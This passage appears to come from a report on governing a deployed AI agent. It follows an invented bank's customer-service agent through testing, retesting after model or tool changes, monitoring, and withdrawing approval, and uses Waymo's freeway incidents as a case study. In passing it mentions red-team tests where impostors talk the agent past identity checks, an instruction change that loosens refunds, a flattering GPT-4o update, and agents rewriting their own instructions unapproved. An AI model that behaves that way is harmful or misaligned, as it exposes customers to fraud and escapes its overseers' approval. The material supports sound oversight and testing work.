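The invented bank is not a frontier developer, but FCA rules require larger UK banks to appoint a "whistleblowers' champion", normally a non-executive director. The bank could let testers write to the champion directly and have the champion review any dismissal of anyone who had recently objected to a release. The bank should also count objections. If testers had a real worry about one release in 20 and always said so, the chance of hearing no objection in 60 releases would be only about 5%.

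### The committee's decision

The committee considers narrowing the agent's permissions. It could remove the contact-details tool, or keep it and have the software hold each change until a staff member approves it.

If customers asked for 4,000 changes a month and staff spent six minutes on each, the work would take 400 hours a month, or nearly three full-time people. Removal would also be no safer if staff made more wrongful changes than the agent would.

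Approval helps only if the employee checks something the agent did not. An impostor with stolen details will produce a convincing transcript, so reading it for 30 seconds would achieve little. The employee should ring the customer on the old number. At three minutes a request, these calls would take 200 hours a month and, at £20 an hour, cost £4,000, the same as the assumed loss from one account takeover. Customers who no longer have the old number would need to show identification at a branch.

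The committee chooses to require employee approval for changes, but keeps the tool switched off until the bank has retested it. Testers first try to make a change without approval, to confirm that the code blocks it. They then slip 100 requests from invented impostors into the employees' queue.

| Impostors the staff miss | Upper bound on the share missed | Wrongful changes this allows a month |
|---|---|---|
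| 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 0.6 |
| 1 of 100 | 4.7% | 0.9 |
| 2 of 100 | 6.2% | 1.2 |

The last column shows the bound multiplied by the 20 wrongful changes that the agent's own tests allow. The head of customer service may switch the tool on if there is no more than one miss; otherwise, the case returns to the committee.

The multiplication is valid only if impostors who fool the agent are no better than others at fooling staff. A thief who has stolen the customer's phone would defeat both checks, because the employee would ring the thief. The committee therefore adds a 24-hour delay before security codes go to a new number, and has the bank send a warning to the customer's existing email address. Some customers who have just changed phones will have to wait a day, and the committee records that it has accepted this drawback on their behalf.

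## When a change requires new tests and a new sign-off

Suppose the bank's staff pass the committee's test and the agent takes over all 200,000 monthly conversations with its contact-details tool switched on. The approval covers that version, with those tools and permissions, for the bank's current customers and at that volume. The upper bound in the sign-off applies to one version and one mix of calls, so it may no longer hold after either changes.

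| Change | What it undermines | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| New model from the supplier | Every result that depended on the model | The new model accepts an impostor's story that the old one would have queried |
| Edited instruction | Results for any call the wording might affect | "Be warmer with callers" makes the agent quicker to pay refunds |
| New tool or data source | The action inventory and the risk tier | The agent can now read mortgage records |
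| New group of customers | The match between test calls and real ones | Teenagers with their first account start to ring |
| Rise in volume | The monthly harm that the approver accepted | The bank buys a rival and calls double |
| Incident | Confidence that the tests would have found such a fault | The agent reads an address to a stranger |

Many organisations start a review only when an engineer changes the software. New customers, extra calls and incidents involve no new code, so someone outside engineering has to report them.

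### Sorting changes

A full retest after every change would discourage engineers from fixing small faults. The independent reviewer can instead sort each change, starting at the top of this list and stopping at the first description that fits:

- *Full retest*: the change replaces or retrains the model, rewrites instructions that apply to every call, or raises the risk tier. The testers repeat all the tier's minimum tests.
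- *Partial retest*: the change affects particular actions, callers, data or volumes. The testers repeat the tests for every class it could affect, add a random sample of other calls, and recalculate the possible harm.
- *Record only*: the reviewer can explain in writing why the change cannot affect what the agent does or whom it could hurt. Moving old logs to a cheaper server would probably qualify.

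Full and partial retests both end in a new sign-off. If the reviewer cannot decide between two treatments, the change gets the heavier one.

The random sample in a partial retest is meant to catch side effects, but it reliably finds only frequent ones. A sample of 300 calls has a 95% chance of revealing a new fault that occurs once in 100 calls, but only a 26% chance if the fault occurs once in 1,000. Rarer faults can therefore build up over several partial retests, and changes can interact, as they did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The bank could require a full retest after every fifth partial one or once a year, whichever comes first.

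### The supplier replaces the model

A new model requires a full retest, even if the supplier describes it as better in every way. All 30,000 runs tested the old model, and so did the fraud investigators' attempts to talk their way past the identity check.

The earlier inventory is still valid if the tools and permissions are the same. So are the earlier tests that sent values directly to the refund tool, because the tool's code has not changed. The testers can also reuse their scenarios, but they should write some new ones, since engineers may have adjusted the agent's instructions until it passed the old set.

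Testers should also compare the old and new models scenario by scenario. Even if both fail 30 times in 30,000 runs, the new model may fail on different calls, perhaps mostly those from callers with a speech impairment.

### The refund limit rises to £2,000

Raising the refund limit from £500 to £2,000 requires a partial retest if the tier stays the same. The testers repeat the boundary tests at the new limit, both for single refunds and for the day's total. They also check that the engineers changed the limit in both the tool's code and the agent's instructions. If only the instructions changed, the agent could promise a customer a £1,500 refund that the tool would block.

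The old tests provide no evidence about refunds between £500 and £2,000, which staff used to handle. Suppose customers ask for 2,000 of these refunds a month, averaging £1,100, and the testers run 300 calls with such requests.

| | No valid refund refused in 300 runs | One refused |
|---|---|---|
| Large refunds that the agent could wrongly refuse each month | 20 | 31 |
| Possible loss to customers | £22,000 | £35,000 |
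| Total with smaller refunds and contact details | £41,000 | £53,000 |

A single failure would therefore take the total over the bank's £50,000 threshold and send the change to the committee. The higher limit also makes fraud more attractive. A caller with a made-up complaint could previously extract £3,500 in a week and could now extract £14,000. Most of that loss would fall on the bank, but the red team should still test for this fraud again.

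### Changes approved in advance

McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers generally have to make a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they significantly change a medical device already on the market. That is a heavy burden for software that its maker expects to retrain often. The FDA has a way to avoid repeating the whole procedure.

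A manufacturer can instead include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* reports that the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. The guidance applies to AI in general. The draft covered only machine learning, according to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025).

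For a change to qualify for advance approval, the device has to keep its intended use, and the manufacturer has to describe the change precisely enough to test it. The approval does not cover a change that falls outside the plan or fails the plan's tests.

At the bank, the committee could approve a plan that lets the head of customer service set the refund limit anywhere up to £2,000. The plan would specify the tests and pass criteria, and the old limit would stay if the agent failed any test.

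Such a plan is poorly suited to a new model. The committee could choose the tests in advance, but a new model may have a fault that nobody thought to test for, and the committee would have given up its chance to hear a tester's doubts. Even if a plan allows only five small, independent changes, the agent could end up in any of 32 configurations, most of which nobody has tested. The plan should limit how many changes the bank can make before a full retest, and it should expire.

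### Updates that the bank did not choose

A bank that pays a supplier for access to a model may not control when the model changes. The supplier may retire the old version on a fixed date, or alter a safety filter or hidden instruction without changing the version's name. People who used ChatGPT at work in April 2025 got the flattering version of GPT-4o without choosing it.

Regulation gives the bank little help. SR 26-2 asks banks to understand a supplier's model even when its code is secret, but it excludes agents. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA, adds that small banks have limited leverage over a major provider. Customers will complain to the bank, but it shares responsibility for an agent with others. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety research, describe that responsibility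 as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, none of which can ensure safety alone.

The contract should therefore guarantee a dated version, notice of any change, and an overlap between the old and new versions long enough for a full retest. If the retest takes six weeks, 30 days' notice is too short. A bank that cannot get these terms could run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, where nobody else can update it. The bank would then have to find and fix the model's security weaknesses itself.

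The bank also needs a way to notice unannounced changes. Serious failures are too rare to reveal a change quickly, but a shift in common behaviour can. Suppose the testers run the same 200 calls every night, and the agent normally passes 40 of them to staff. Chance alone would take the count below 23 or above 57 less than once a year, so a count outside that range is a good reason to investigate. The check would miss an update that affected only rare cases.

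Sometimes the bank will have to accept an update before it can finish testing, for instance when the supplier closes a security hole. It could sensibly follow CRA's advice for models that enter use before full validation, which is to document limitations, restrict use temporarily, monitor more closely and set a deadline for the missing work. For example, the bank could let the agent answer questions but send all refunds, card requests and changes of details to staff until the retest is complete.

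An agent can also change itself. Huo and colleagues recommend that organisations use an agent's past successes and failures to update its instructions, memory or tools. These updates may make the agent more reliable, but each one creates a version that nobody has approved. The researchers also ask who audits an agent that changes its own behaviour. The bank could collect the lessons and release them together as one change, which the reviewer would sort like any other.

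### Waymo's freeway closures

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, shows how an approved system can fail when familiar surroundings change. It began offering freeway rides to the public in late 2025. By 20 April 2026, its safety committee was reviewing incidents from that spring, according to Neowin. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* reported that the company paused freeway rides in May while it improved how its software handled construction zones and flooded roads.

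In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, wrote that the software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo began installing new software to fix this on 16 June (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, copy of the federal record, 2026). The cars returned to freeways in July (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026).

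The problem came back, with at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to a later recall notice cited by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited two incidents. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

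Waymo updated its software again on 6 November. Wilkins reports that three cars entered a coned-off stretch a few days after that update, but the department dates its three-car incident to 5 November, the day before the update. If Wilkins has the order right, the second fix failed within days.

On 11 November, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that a spokesman called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and fixes that followed similar incidents on 18 May. The order became public on 17 November. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority, so the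 pause covered all five areas that had such rides. Rides on city streets continued, at more than half a million a week.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The company reported no collisions or injuries from those incidents, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). The other recall concerned police directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision. Before its cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo has to convince the department that they can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

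Waymo's overall safety record is strong. The company calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). That 82% reduction implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes. A smaller independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). The reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

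These figures are compatible with the ban. A count of injury crashes leaves out a car that speeds past road workers without hitting anyone. Most of the miles also probably came from city streets, since public freeway rides were less than a year old when the count ended in June. The average is therefore weak evidence about safety on a freeway with a lane closed, just as the bank's overall failure rate is weak evidence about cards that the fraud team has frozen.

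An organisation should also not assume that a fix works. Federal investigators are examining whether a 2025 Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the update. When the bank fixes a fault, it should test many variations of the condition that caused it, then restore the agent's permission for a small share of those calls before restoring it for all of them.

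### Checking the live failure rate

Live monitoring can show whether the failure rate is higher than the rate assumed at sign-off. In the bank's tests, the upper bound on wrongly refused refunds was 0.136% of calls. Suppose one employee reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations a month, at three minutes each. If the true rate were 0.136%, the employee would find about four wrongful refusals a month on average. The chance of finding ten or more would be below 1%, so ten is a reasonable alarm level.

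The alarm is slow. If the failure rate doubled, the employee would have only a 30% chance of finding ten failures in a given month, and about a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three months. Reading more conversations would help, as would the automatic alerts that Huo and colleagues recommend for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps. Staff could read every flagged conversation as well as the random sample, but should count the two separately, because including flagged conversations would inflate the estimated failure rate.

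For account takeovers, the bank can count the attempts that staff stopped. The committee assumed that the agent would wrongly accept up to 20 changes of contact details a month, and that staff would catch nearly all of them. If staff catch 35 in one month, the agent is almost certainly doing worse than assumed, although no customer has lost anything. A low count is weaker evidence that the agent is doing well, because staff may be missing impostors too.

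The bank should also check that real calls still resemble the test calls. If calls about cards frozen by the fraud team rise from 400 a month to 1,200, the possible harm triples even if the failure rate stays the same.

### Withdrawing approval

The bank should decide before release what will end the approval, when nobody yet has a failure to explain away. It could adopt this rule:

- The whole agent stops if the live version differs from the approved one, or if a customer suffers severe harm and nobody can tell which part of the agent caused it.
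- One tool, or one kind of call, stops if it causes a customer severe harm, if monitoring reaches an alarm level, or if a fault returns after a fix.
- The approval lapses on its end date, or when volume exceeds the figure in the sign-off.

The duty manager can stop the agent immediately, but only whoever approved the release can restart it, and only with new evidence about the condition that failed. California's rules for driverless cars work similarly. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend a permit immediately when it finds an unreasonable risk, and a suspension has no set length (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 but barred Waymo only from freeways, which let a useful service continue.

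Stopping a tool after one severe case is reasonable because another failure could cost a customer her savings, while a pause means a few days of extra work for the bank's staff. The committee accepted that up to 0.6 wrongful changes a month might get past staff, so even if its assumptions were right, the tool could stop every seven weeks or so. If the investigation finds no new weakness, the committee can restart the tool quickly.

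The rule also depends on having people to take over. If the whole agent stopped and each call took six minutes, the bank would need 20,000 hours of staff time a month, or more than 130 employees. If it had already let those people go, it would be under strong pressure to keep a faulty agent running. The bank should keep a narrower approved version ready, with a model that the supplier still supports, and practise switching to it.
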